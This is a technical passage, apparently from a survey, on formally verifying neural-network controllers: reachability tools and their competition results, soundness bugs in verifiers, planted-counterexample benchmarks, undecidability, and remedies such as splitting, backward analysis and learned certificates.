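The small plant x' = x + u comes from dx/dt = u with a control period of 1. Its Taylor model, x + tu, has no error. Interval arithmetic also found the exact range of commands for controller A. Yet combining these two exact results gave an overestimate, [-1.5, 1.5].

Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this step, which amounts to assuming the controller might output either extreme in every state. Zhang, Ruan and Xu report the same problem when people connect a tool for networks to a tool for plants. Each tool gives tight results on its own part, but the combined enclosure becomes loose within a few control steps.

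The solution is to pass on the network's output as a formula in x rather than as a range. If u = -0.5x + 0.125(ε₂ - ε₁), substituting it into x + tu gives

(1 - 0.5t)x + 0.125t(ε₂ - ε₁),

so the controller's pull towards zero offsets the starting state, as it does in the real loop. At t = 1, this is the zonotope result of [-0.75, 0.75]. It also shows that |x| never exceeds 1 during the period.

Everett and colleagues do this for linear plants with linear bounds on the network. They describe the next set of states by its flat faces and compute how far out each face must be. For each face, they use the upper bound on a command if a larger command pushes the state towards that face, and the lower bound otherwise. The calculation also allows for sensor errors and disturbances within known limits. Other tools, such as ReachNN and Verisig 2.0, write the network's output as a polynomial plus an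 error interval, so the network and the plant use the same format.

### How the four tools of 2026 do it

The tools in ARCH-COMP's neural-network category combine these ingredients differently, as Sasaki and colleagues describe:

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes, layer by layer | set-based methods for linear and nonlinear equations |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models from the older tool Flow* |
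| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models with interval arithmetic |
| immrax | linear bounds from CROWN | intervals or flat-sided sets (polytopes) |

CROWN-Reach symbolically substitutes the network's linear bounds into the plant's Taylor models. It can compute the bounds on a GPU, which allows for very large networks, while the Taylor models are computed on CPU cores. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, so it has to convert between them in every control period.

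The approach in immrax is the most unusual. In its simplest form, it writes differential equations for the lower and upper limits of each state variable, so a plant with six variables becomes a system with twelve. A single run of this larger system traces out a box that contains every run of the original. For tighter results, immrax can instead follow a polytope along a central run. The approach is very fast, but it covers only the version of the loop in which the controller updates continuously.

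Verifying VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, takes an extra step because its networks output nine scores, one per advisory, rather than a command. CROWN-Reach bounds all the scores over the current set and checks that the same advisory has the best score throughout. If so, the analysis can continue with a single command. That advisory also determines which network runs next, because the system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. CORA and JuliaReach didn't support this kind of system, so their teams wrote custom programs for it.

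The following table gives the time in seconds for some of the verified problems. TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| TORA, ReLU network | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | no result |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | unknown | 67 | 825 | no result |
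| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | no result |

No method is best on every problem. JuliaReach is quick on the smooth sigmoid network, but its team found the approximation error for the ReLU network hard to control. CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it couldn't verify the double pendulum. The running times don't include the work the teams did to adjust their settings for each problem. All the tools ran on the same hardware, but they use different programming languages, which affects their speed.

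Zhang, Ruan and Xu's tool, DeepNNC, simulates the loop at selected starting states instead of enclosing the network or the plant. It relies on a constant K that limits how fast the result can change between those states. If two starting states are a distance d apart, no state between them can lead to a result above the average of their two results plus Kd/2. In the developers' tests, DeepNNC was on average 37 to 768 times faster than three tools based on Taylor models.

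The proof depends on an accurate K, though. For controller A, K is 0.5, and simulating just -1 and 1 gives the exact upper limit of 0.5. Controller B gives the same two results, so anyone who estimated K from a few ordinary runs would "prove" the same limit, although the state can reach 2.4. The correct K for controller B is 200.5 because the spike has steep sides.

### When the verifier is wrong

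A tool's proof also depends on the tool's arithmetic and code being correct. Computers round almost every result, and a lower limit that is rounded up even slightly may no longer be valid. Careful implementations therefore round lower limits down and upper limits up (outward rounding), but this is slower and isn't available everywhere. For example, PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, can run on a CPU or a GPU, but its stated guarantee of soundness under rounding is for CPU calculations.

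A simple way to test a verifier is to shrink the input set to a single point, where the correct bound is the network's output. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies this test to auto_LiRPA, the library that computes linear bounds for α,β-CROWN and CROWN-Reach. In the library's forward mode, 23 of the lower bounds were above the true value, which a guaranteed lower bound must never be. CROWN-Reach's developers say they use CROWN and α-CROWN, so this finding doesn't directly cast doubt on their results.

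#### Planting counterexamples

A false "verified" result is hard to catch on a difficult problem because nobody knows the right answer. Marabou, another network verifier, reported proving every instance of one benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023. No other tool could find a counterexample, and the organisers learned only later that the results were unsound.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by training networks to contain known counterexamples. The researchers trained each of 26 small networks to misclassify up to ten chosen inputs by a narrow margin while classifying everything else around them correctly, even under attack. They then attacked each network with a much stronger search, of 1,000 restarts with 5,000 steps each, and a standard collection of other attacks. They discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks found, which left 206. In the two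 networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs. These counterexamples are the same kind of defect as controller B's spike, but in networks with 10 to 75 inputs.

Every "verified" answer on these 206 problems is therefore wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave such answers on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace groups of neighbouring values with their mean. On one of these networks, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine problems with one setting and six with another. Marabou's 2023 version wrongly verified 29 of 30 problems on three other networks. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version wrongly verified none, although neither supported every network.

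A bug in auto_LiRPA caused the pooling errors. The library treated neighbouring groups as if they never overlapped, so when they did, it computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. It wouldn't have affected the controllers in ARCH-COMP, which are simple networks without pooling layers. But it had gone unnoticed in a library used by some of the most successful verifiers. Two tools produced the same error because they shared that library, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they use the same code.

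#### Wrong answers in 2026

VNN-COMP has since adopted problems of this kind. Its 2026 edition used 60 problems from SoundnessBench and 100 logic puzzles converted into networks, half of them with a solution and half without. Ladner and colleagues count the wrong answers of each of the 13 tools on the 3,373 problems of the main track:

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
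| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These numbers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and only false proofs make a verifier unsound. Agate's total, for example, is partly due to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two kinds of error.

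The organisers also tightened the rules on counterexamples. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance and still count, so two tools could give opposite answers to the same problem and both be right. Since 2026, the input has to meet the conditions exactly. If the network's output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.

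Vibecheck came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, which wrote almost all of the code. None of its over 3,000 answers were wrong, which is a better record than some hand-written tools have but doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs.

SoundnessBench has no closed-loop equivalent, and none of the twelve ARCH-COMP problems contains a planted failure. The best available evidence that the tools are sound is that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted one another in 2026 when all three gave a definite verdict. Their agreement is fairly reassuring because they use largely separate code.

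#### Proofs that another program can check

A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, trusted program can check it. VNN-COMP's organisers want to require this eventually. Alternatively, developers can prove the verifier itself correct. *TorchLean* (2026) does this for interval bounds in the proof assistant Lean and also includes a basic version of CROWN, but the full α,β-CROWN method was still in progress. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers only the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input set. The proof uses the programming language Dafny, and researchers test Dafny's own verifier and compiler for bugs too.

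It isn't clear how much these bugs matter in practice. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a tool that found several soundness bugs in commercial programs that chip designers trust to approve their hardware. Its author works on finding such bugs but is not fully convinced that they pose much danger. A bug does harm only if it produces a false proof for an unsafe system, and most bugs probably don't. This is less reassuring for a controller that someone might attack, because an attacker could look for a system on which the verifier fails.

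### When the deployed network differs from the analysed one

Even a perfect verifier usually analyses a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so its results depend on the order in which it does them. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next.

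Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that bounds on the exact network's outputs can fail to contain the outputs of the deployed one. They also tampered with an image classifier so that its behaviour depended on the number format or the order of additions. One version classified 98.11% of its test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tried, including several from the CROWN family, missed the altered behaviour in at least two of the tests.

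A network that nobody has tampered with normally differs from its exact-arithmetic version only by small rounding errors, which an engineer can treat as a disturbance. If rounding changes controller A's command by at most 0.001 in each period, the state will never be more than 0.002 from where it would otherwise be, because the loop halves any earlier error each period. The limit of 2 leaves plenty of room for this. For a large network, however, the engineer has to justify the bound on the rounding error.

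The deliberate attack is harder to rule out. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that withstands it, but they point out that the problem becomes manageable if the hardware always performs the same operations in the same order, because the verifier can then follow that order and use the same rounding. This approach suits embedded controllers better than large graphics processors. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

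Verifiers can also analyse the program that runs on the machine instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. About 3% of the verdicts were wrong and most were inconclusive, so for now this approach can prove much less than analysing the mathematical network and still isn't fully sound.

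## Why the enclosures grow too large, and what can be done

Reachability tools often return "unknown" for controllers that are safe, because the excess in their enclosures builds up from one control period to the next. More computation can remove some of this excess. In other cases, the analyst has to prove a weaker claim or change the controller, and some questions have no general algorithm.

### Two periods of controller A

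Interval arithmetic can't prove that controller A is safe for more than one period. The bound it computes for |x| rises from 1 to 1.5 after one period and to 2.25 after two, which is above the limit of 2, although every true state is between -0.25 and 0.25 after two periods. The enclosure grows by half in each period while the true set shrinks by half, so the enclosure is 9 times as wide as the true set after two periods and about 59,000 times as wide after ten.

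The excess here comes from ignoring how the command depends on the state. In two or more dimensions, the shape of the enclosure can add further excess, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees in each period without changing its size, and the tool can store only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around the tilted square is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. In the next period, the tool rotates that box and draws a larger one around it. After eight periods, the square is back in its original position, but the box is 16 times as wide. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, attributes much of the rapid error growth in early closed-loop tools to this effect. Zonotopes can tilt with the states, so they suffer less from it.

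For controller A, one cut is enough for a proof. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always inactive, so the command is between -0.5 and 0 and the next state is between -0.5 and 1. By symmetry, the states from -1 to 0 lead to states between -1 and 0.5. Both ranges lie within the initial set, which runs from -1 to 1, so every state in that set leads to a state in the same set. This proves that |x| never exceeds 1, however long the system runs. A set that no run can leave is called an invariant.

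A tool that doesn't look for an invariant can lose this proof again. The table gives the largest |x| that each calculation allows.

| Periods | True value | No splitting | Split at 0 once, at the start | Split at 0 in every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 5.0625 | 2.5625 | 1 |

Splitting once only delays the failure from the second period to the fourth, because the pieces soon overlap zero again.

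### What no algorithm can do

Some of the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the tools. For a single pass through a ReLU network, deciding whether any input in one flat-sided region gives an output in another is NP-complete, as Schilling and Zimmermann recount in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024). Katz and colleagues published the proof in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired some flaws in it, mainly in how it represented real numbers.

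NP-complete means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but that no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Once we know which neurons are active, the network becomes linear and the problem is easy to solve. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, or about 10³⁰ for the 100 neurons of the cruise control network. Tools can still solve the problem in practice because most neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout a small region, which leaves far fewer patterns to check.

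The reachability problem is even harder when the network runs in a loop with no time limit. Schilling and Zimmermann prove, by making the controller simulate a computer, that the problem is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

A two-counter machine is a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one (zero stays zero), jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. With suitable encoding, it can carry out any computation. The halting problem is to determine whether the machine will ever stop, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

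Three numbers describe the machine completely at any moment: the current line and the two counters. The network reads these numbers and outputs the next three. To do so, it needs a switch for each line ℓ that is 1 when the machine is on that line and 0 otherwise. The spike in controller B has the right shape for this. If z is the current line minus ℓ, then

ReLU(z + 1) - 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z - 1)

is 1 when z = 0 and 0 at every other whole number. The switches ensure that only the current instruction changes the numbers. Subtraction is easy, since a ReLU already stops at zero. The plant does no work at all and simply returns the network's output as the next state.

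This system reaches the "stop" line if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that solved every reachability problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The network in the proof needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and its weights are whole numbers. There is just one starting state, so splitting the initial set can't help.

This result is less discouraging for engineers than it sounds, because its proof needs exact arithmetic and counters that can grow forever, which real machines don't have. The result also doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, such as the one for controller A, which covers unlimited time.

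With a fixed number of periods, the problem is decidable if the plant also consists of linear pieces. The ReLU network and the plant each turn a flat-sided set into finitely many flat-sided sets, so there is a finite list of sets to compare with the unsafe region. The list can be extremely long, since 100 neurons over 50 periods have up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ patterns of activity. An analyst could also check one period, then two, and so on, which would eventually find any failure but would never finish on a safe system.

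Most plants aren't piecewise linear. The unicycle's equations, for example, contain sines and cosines, which bend the flat sides of a reachable set into curves that a tool usually can't represent exactly. The tool then has to use an enclosure, and the excess starts to build up.

### Three benchmarks that resist proof

The 2026 competition results suggest several practical causes. In CartPole, the network acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement applies from 8 to 10 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 decisions, compared with 50 for cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency is why most tools fail. If each period made the enclosure 1% wider than necessary, it would be 1.6 times the necessary width after 50 periods and 145 times after 500. The target is also very small, because the cart's position, the pole's angle and its rate of turn must all be within 0.001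 of zero.

No tool has proved the full spacecraft docking requirement. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement's curved boundary, but the thin margin probably matters at least as much. The speed limit is 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance to the other craft. At the nearest corner of the initial set, the distance is 99 and the limit is 0.403, while the highest starting speed is 0.396, so the enclosure starts with less than 2% to spare. JuliaReach did find a proof after its team halved the range of starting velocities in both directions, which reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198. The curved boundary also can't explain why CORA's enclosure exploded over time.

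The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has twelve state variables. Six of them start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4, and the drone has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. With this many variables, there are more products and sines to approximate and more ways for an enclosure to fit badly.

Faster software doesn't solve these problems by itself. Between 2025 and 2026, a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model code cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the verdicts of the four tools stayed essentially the same.

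### Splitting the set

Splitting is the most direct remedy. With interval arithmetic on controller A, the enclosure after one period overshoots by half the width of a piece on each side. A single piece of width 2 gives a limit of 1.5 instead of the true 0.5, two pieces give 1, and ten give 0.6. Halving the excess takes twice as many pieces in one dimension but 64 times as many in six, so splitting takes far more computation for a system like the quadrotor.

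CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor by dividing three of the six uncertain ranges into eight parts and a fourth into two, which made 1,024 pieces. Checking them took about a hundred times as long as CORA's proof, even in parallel, so a better way of representing the sets can be much faster than splitting. But splitting can also work where CORA's sets fail, as with the less robust double pendulum controller, which CROWN-Reach verified with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72.

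These teams cut the initial set into a regular grid, which wastes effort on easy pieces. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a tool that decides where to cut during the analysis. It treats the whole run as one large calculation, with a copy of the network and the plant for each period. If the bounds are too loose, it can cut the set of states at any period, not just at the start, or separate the cases where a particular neuron is active and inactive. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible cut would tighten the result, and chooses on that basis.

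Cutting at later periods helps for the same reason as with controller A, where the pieces soon overlap zero again. With 96 pieces in both cases, it made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control than cutting only at the start. It took 25% and 15% more computing time, respectively.

CLIPPER normally draws a new box around the states after every period, which is fast but discards the relationships between variables. If the check fails at some period, CLIPPER can recompute the set for that period with linear bounds that go back to the starting state. The boxes still cause a wrapping problem, which Akinwande and colleagues think is why CORA beats CLIPPER on the unicycle and the navigation robot, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns.

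They tested CLIPPER on versions of the competition problems in which the plant moves in discrete steps. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold, more than any of the five other tools they ran. No tool could prove the quadrotor or spacecraft docking requirements, not even CORA, which can prove the original quadrotor problem. The discrete plant behaves somewhat differently from the original, so a proof for one version doesn't carry over to the other.

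### Proving a smaller claim

When splitting takes too long, the analyst can shrink the initial set until the proof succeeds. This helps if the machine can be kept from starting outside the smaller set, but that set is often too small to be useful in practice.

JuliaReach took about 10 seconds to verify the quadrotor for a trillionth of the volume of the required initial set. Covering the whole set with boxes of that size would take a trillion proofs, or about 300,000 years at the same speed on one machine.

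CORA's partial proof for CartPole, which took 227 seconds, is much closer to complete. It covers 40% of the width in each of the four dimensions, so three boxes of that size per dimension, or 81 in total, would cover everything. Verifying all 81 would take about five hours at the same speed. However, the outer boxes start further from the balanced position and are probably harder to verify than the middle one.

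### Training a controller that is easier to verify

An engineer who can still change the controller can do better by training it on sets of states. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One learned from individual states by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other learned from sets of states, so each update of its weights took into account the network's behaviour over a whole set. This presumably encourages the network to give similar commands in neighbouring states, which keeps the enclosures small.

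| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, with 640 pieces | 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s, with 225 pieces |

CORA verified the controller trained on sets about 180 times faster than the first controller, which it could verify only by splitting repeatedly. Two other tools also did better on the controller trained on sets. CROWN-Reach needed far fewer pieces for it, and JuliaReach could verify only that one. These results come from two controllers for one simple robot, so they don't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

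This remedy requires the network to react similarly in neighbouring states, so it may control the machine less well where a sharp change is the right response. It also doesn't help someone who has to check a finished controller from a supplier.

### Working backwards from the unsafe region

Forward analysis computes all the states the system can reach, including many that are irrelevant to safety. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe region and computes which states lead into it. If none of these states are in the initial set, the system is safe.

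For controller A, a state lands beyond the limit of 2 after one period only if |x| is more than 4, and after two periods only if |x| is more than 8. These sets move away from the initial set, so there is no danger. For controller B, the first backward step also finds the states between about 0.798 and 0.802. A guided search tends to miss these failures, but the backward calculation leads straight to them because it starts from the failure.

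Backward analysis is difficult because neural networks generally can't be run in reverse. If a ReLU outputs zero, its input could have been any negative number. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) avoids inverting the network. The method first ignores the network and computes a box containing every state from which some permitted command would lead into the unsafe region. It then uses CROWN to bound the network's actual commands over this box with linear functions. Finally, it shrinks the box to the states from which a command within these bounds could lead into the unsafe region. The result is still an overestimate, so it can't miss a dangerous state. Each repetition of the procedure takes the analysis back another period.

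In their main example, a robot heads towards an obstacle and passes on one side or the other depending on exactly where it starts. A forward analysis that uses a single convex set has to include everything between the two routes, including the obstacle. The forward tool therefore ran for 0.5 seconds and failed to prove safety, while the backward analysis proved it in 2.35 seconds. Splitting the initial set would help only if the cut followed the boundary between starting points that lead to different routes, which may be hard to find.

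Backward enclosures grow too, since each one becomes the target for the next step back. Rober and colleagues reduced this growth by going over the results again and requiring each state to pass through all the later sets on its way to the target. In a test on another system, this cut the error of the last set by 88% and took 2.5 times as long. Their method handles only linear plants.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends backward analysis to nonlinear plants and combines it with forward analysis. Its algorithm computes forward sets from the initial set for most of the run and backward sets from the unsafe region for the rest. The system is safe if the forward sets never touch the unsafe region and the last one doesn't touch any of the backward sets. Neither analysis has to cover the full time limit, so each has less time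 to accumulate excess. A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, so the forward part covers at least three quarters of the periods, and 47 of 50 for the unicycle.

Reach requirements are harder to handle this way. For these requirements, the backward set must contain only states that are certain to reach the goal, so the algorithm has to underestimate the set rather than overestimate it. It proposes a box and uses forward analysis to check that every state in the box reaches the goal, which adds many forward calculations.

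### Computing the worst margin for every state

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis also works backwards, but it computes a number for every state instead of a set. The number V is the worst margin that any run from that state can have before the time limit, so it resembles a robustness value for the worst possible disturbance. A state is unsafe if V is zero or less. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, the rule is

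V(x) = min( margin of x now, lowest V of any possible next state ).

The calculation begins at the time limit, where V is the current margin, and works back one step at a time. For controller B, the state 0.80 has a margin of 1.2, but its next state is 2.4, where the margin is -0.4, so V(0.80) = -0.4. For a plant that moves continuously, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which a program solves on a grid of states.

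This Hamilton-Jacobi method needs no boxes or zonotopes, so it has no wrapping effect. Lin and colleagues compared it with NNV 2.0 on a rover with a neural controller that steers around an obstacle. The controller's estimate of its position could be wrong by up to half a metre in each direction. NNV's set of unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi set for a time limit of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Part of this difference in size comes from NNV drawing a box around its set after every step, as its documentation recommends. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis took about 27 seconds on one GPU.

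In a related test with a conventional controller, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from every grid state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found.

The grid is the main drawback. The rover has three state variables, so a grid with 100 points along each has a million states. The quadrotor has twelve, so its grid would need 10²⁴. A grid can also miss what happens between its points. One with points at 0.75 and 0.85 but none in between would miss the spike in controller B. This was less of a risk for the rover, because the bounds on its network allowed for position errors larger than the grid spacing. Still, the solution on a grid is an approximation, and its boundary isn't guaranteed to be conservative everywhere.

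### Checking an invariant

An invariant set avoids accumulation because the analyst has to check only one period. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and every state in it must lead to a state that is also in it. The last condition is usually the hardest to meet.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, check it with two existing tools. The first bounds the network's commands over the proposed set. The second, the general logic solver Z3, checks whether any command within those bounds could take the system out of the set. If the check fails, the algorithm cuts the set at its midpoint in each dimension and repeats the check on every piece. On controller A, this gives the proof from the start of this section, where the interval from -1 to 1 fails as a whole but passes after one cut at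 0.

They tested it on an object that a network steers through a two-dimensional maze. For networks with up to two layers of 1,024 neurons, the check took about five seconds at most. Giving Z3 the network and the plant as one formula was far slower and timed out after an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. The safety results hold for unlimited time, while the reachability tools JuliaReach and NNV could prove safety only for a limited number of steps and failed in some cases because their enclosures were too large.

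The main limitation is that someone has to propose the invariant. A poor proposal fails even if the controller is safe. For one of the maze networks, the algorithm proved that the proposed set was not an invariant, which leaves open whether that network ever takes the object out of the safe region. The method also assumes that the plant moves in discrete steps, so its results don't cover the time between steps.

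### Training a controller together with its certificate

Recent research tries to produce the controller and the evidence for its safety at the same time. The evidence is a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the system behaves well. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases in every period, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

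For controller A, x² is a Lyapunov function because the next state is 0.5x, whose square is a quarter as large. Since x² can't increase, no run that starts between -1 and 1 can leave that interval. Every such run must also approach zero, which the invariant alone didn't prove. For controller B, x² isn't a Lyapunov function because it rises from 0.64 to 5.76 when the state jumps from 0.80 to 2.4. A barrier function is a weaker certificate that proves only safety. One of its levels separates the initial set from the unsafe region, and no run can cross that level.

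Finding such a function for a complicated system is difficult, so researchers often train a second neural network to be the certificate. Training can enforce the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must then prove that they hold everywhere in a region. This proof is still hard for large networks, but it covers a single period, or a single instant for a continuous plant, instead of 50 or 500 periods in a row.

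Earlier methods usually had to start with a controller and a Lyapunov function that almost worked. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) produces such a pair in its first stage and refines it in the second. It handles plants that move continuously and uses α,β-CROWN to verify the result. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does something similar for known plants that move in discrete steps. It verifies the conditions by mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that can represent whether each neuron is active, and gradually enlarges the verified region.

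Lyapunov functions suit controllers that bring a system to rest at a fixed point, but they are less suitable for controllers that have to follow a moving target, such as one flying a drone along a changing route. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains the controller together with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which any two runs get closer over time. Controller A has this property with ordinary distance, since the gap between two runs halves in every period. Bounds from interval analysis and network verification then prove that runs get closer under the trained metric.

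A single certificate for a large group of machines would have a huge number of inputs. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each robot or vehicle a certificate that depends only on its neighbours. They can also reuse the controllers and certificates in another group with the same structure. They tested the method on teams of robots and lines of vehicles.

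A certificate's guarantee holds only in the region where the verifier has confirmed it, which can be much smaller than the set of states from which the controller works. A suitable certificate may not exist. Lin and colleagues point out that some barrier functions designed to tolerate sensor errors exist only if the errors are small enough. Training can also fail to find a valid certificate for a safe controller, so a failed search is as inconclusive as an "unknown" from a reachability tool.

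## Using search and proof together

If a search finds no violation or a proof attempt fails, the system may still be either safe or unsafe. Using both methods on the same system settles the question more often, because a proof can show that most of the initial set is safe and a search can then concentrate on the rest.

### Simulate, prove, split, simulate again

It makes sense to simulate first, because finding a violation settles the question quickly. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to show that one double pendulum controller breaks its requirement, and 14 minutes to prove that another controller meets a looser one. Starting with a proof can waste a lot of time. No sound tool can prove a false claim, so a tool that keeps splitting an unsafe initial set will run until it times out.

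If no run fails, the tool tries to prove the requirement for the whole initial set. If the enclosure is too large for a proof, the tool splits the set, marks the pieces it can prove safe and splits the others again. The engineer can then run simulations from the unproven pieces, since any failure must start in one of them.

Sasaki and colleagues describe most of this order for CORA. CORA simulates random runs, confirms any violation by validated simulation, and attempts a proof only if it finds none. If the proof fails, it can split the initial set. CROWN-Reach has similar parts: a falsifier that samples runs, bounds for the network and the plant, and a procedure that splits the initial set and checks the pieces in parallel. The competition report doesn't mention any tool simulating again inside the unproved pieces, although this would be easy to add.

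The first simulations should include the corners of the initial set. CROWN-Reach's counterexample for the double pendulum starts with both angles and both speeds at their highest values, and JuliaReach started from the same corner. JuliaReach also falsified the airplane benchmark from the highest corner, within seven control periods. The pendulum's initial set has 16 corners and the airplane's has 64, so trying them all takes very little time.

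### Controller B, piece by piece

Runs of controller B pass from both corners of the initial set, -1 and 1, and from points spaced 0.25 apart between them. However, an attempt to prove safety for the whole initial set fails.

Suppose the tool now halves each piece it can't prove safe with linear bounds. These bounds are exact on any piece where no neuron switches between zero and positive.

| Cut at | Proved safe | Still unproved |
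|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | 0.8125 to 0.875 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 0.78125 | 0.75 to 0.78125 | 0.78125 to 0.8125 |

Every run that starts in a proved piece has its next state between -0.5 and 0.5. Controller B behaves exactly like controller A in that range, so these runs stay safe forever. After six cuts, the only unproved piece is 1.6% of the initial set.

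About 13% of the starting states in this piece fail, compared with 0.2% of the whole initial set. Twenty random simulations therefore have about a 94% chance of finding a failure if they start inside the piece, compared with 4% if they are spread over the whole set. A guided search that starts in the middle of the piece also reaches 0.80, where the next state is 2.4.

The proofs would be useful even if the simulations had found nothing. If 100 random runs inside the unproved piece had found no failures, the rule of three would limit the failing share to 2.95% of the piece, which is 0.046% of the initial set. Without the proofs, the same bound would take about 6,500 runs with no failures. The reduction depends on how much of the initial set the tool can prove safe, and for a system with many state variables the unproved pieces may still make up most of it.

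### VerticalCAS

The VerticalCAS benchmark tests this procedure on a more realistic system. An aircraft is descending towards an intruder aircraft that starts 129 to 133 feet below it. Every second, a neural network picks one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend", and the pilot responds with an acceleration from a short list. For "do not descend", the choices are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, where g is gravitational acceleration. At each of the first ten seconds, the two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically, whatever the pilot chooses.

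CORA and CROWN-Reach checked only two fixed strategies, always taking the middle acceleration and always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The organisers allowed this instead of checking every choice. Both tools gave the same verdicts. The last column shows what these verdicts imply for the full requirement.

| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst-looking acceleration | Every pilot choice |
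|---|---|---|---|
| -19.5 | verified | verified | still open |
| -22.5 | verified | falsified | broken |
| -25.5 | falsified | falsified | broken |
| -28.5 | falsified | falsified | broken |

The requirement covers every strategy for choosing accelerations, so a single failing strategy means the system fails at -22.5, even though it passes with the middle acceleration. At -19.5, the system passes with two strategies, but that doesn't prove it passes with all of them. Choosing the acceleration that looks worst at one moment may prompt a stronger advisory at the next, so a different sequence of choices could be more dangerous.

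With at most three choices per second, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. CROWN-Reach took 0.27 seconds to verify one strategy at -19.5, so checking every sequence at that speed would take about four and a half hours. This seems feasible and would settle the case if none of the enclosures were too large.

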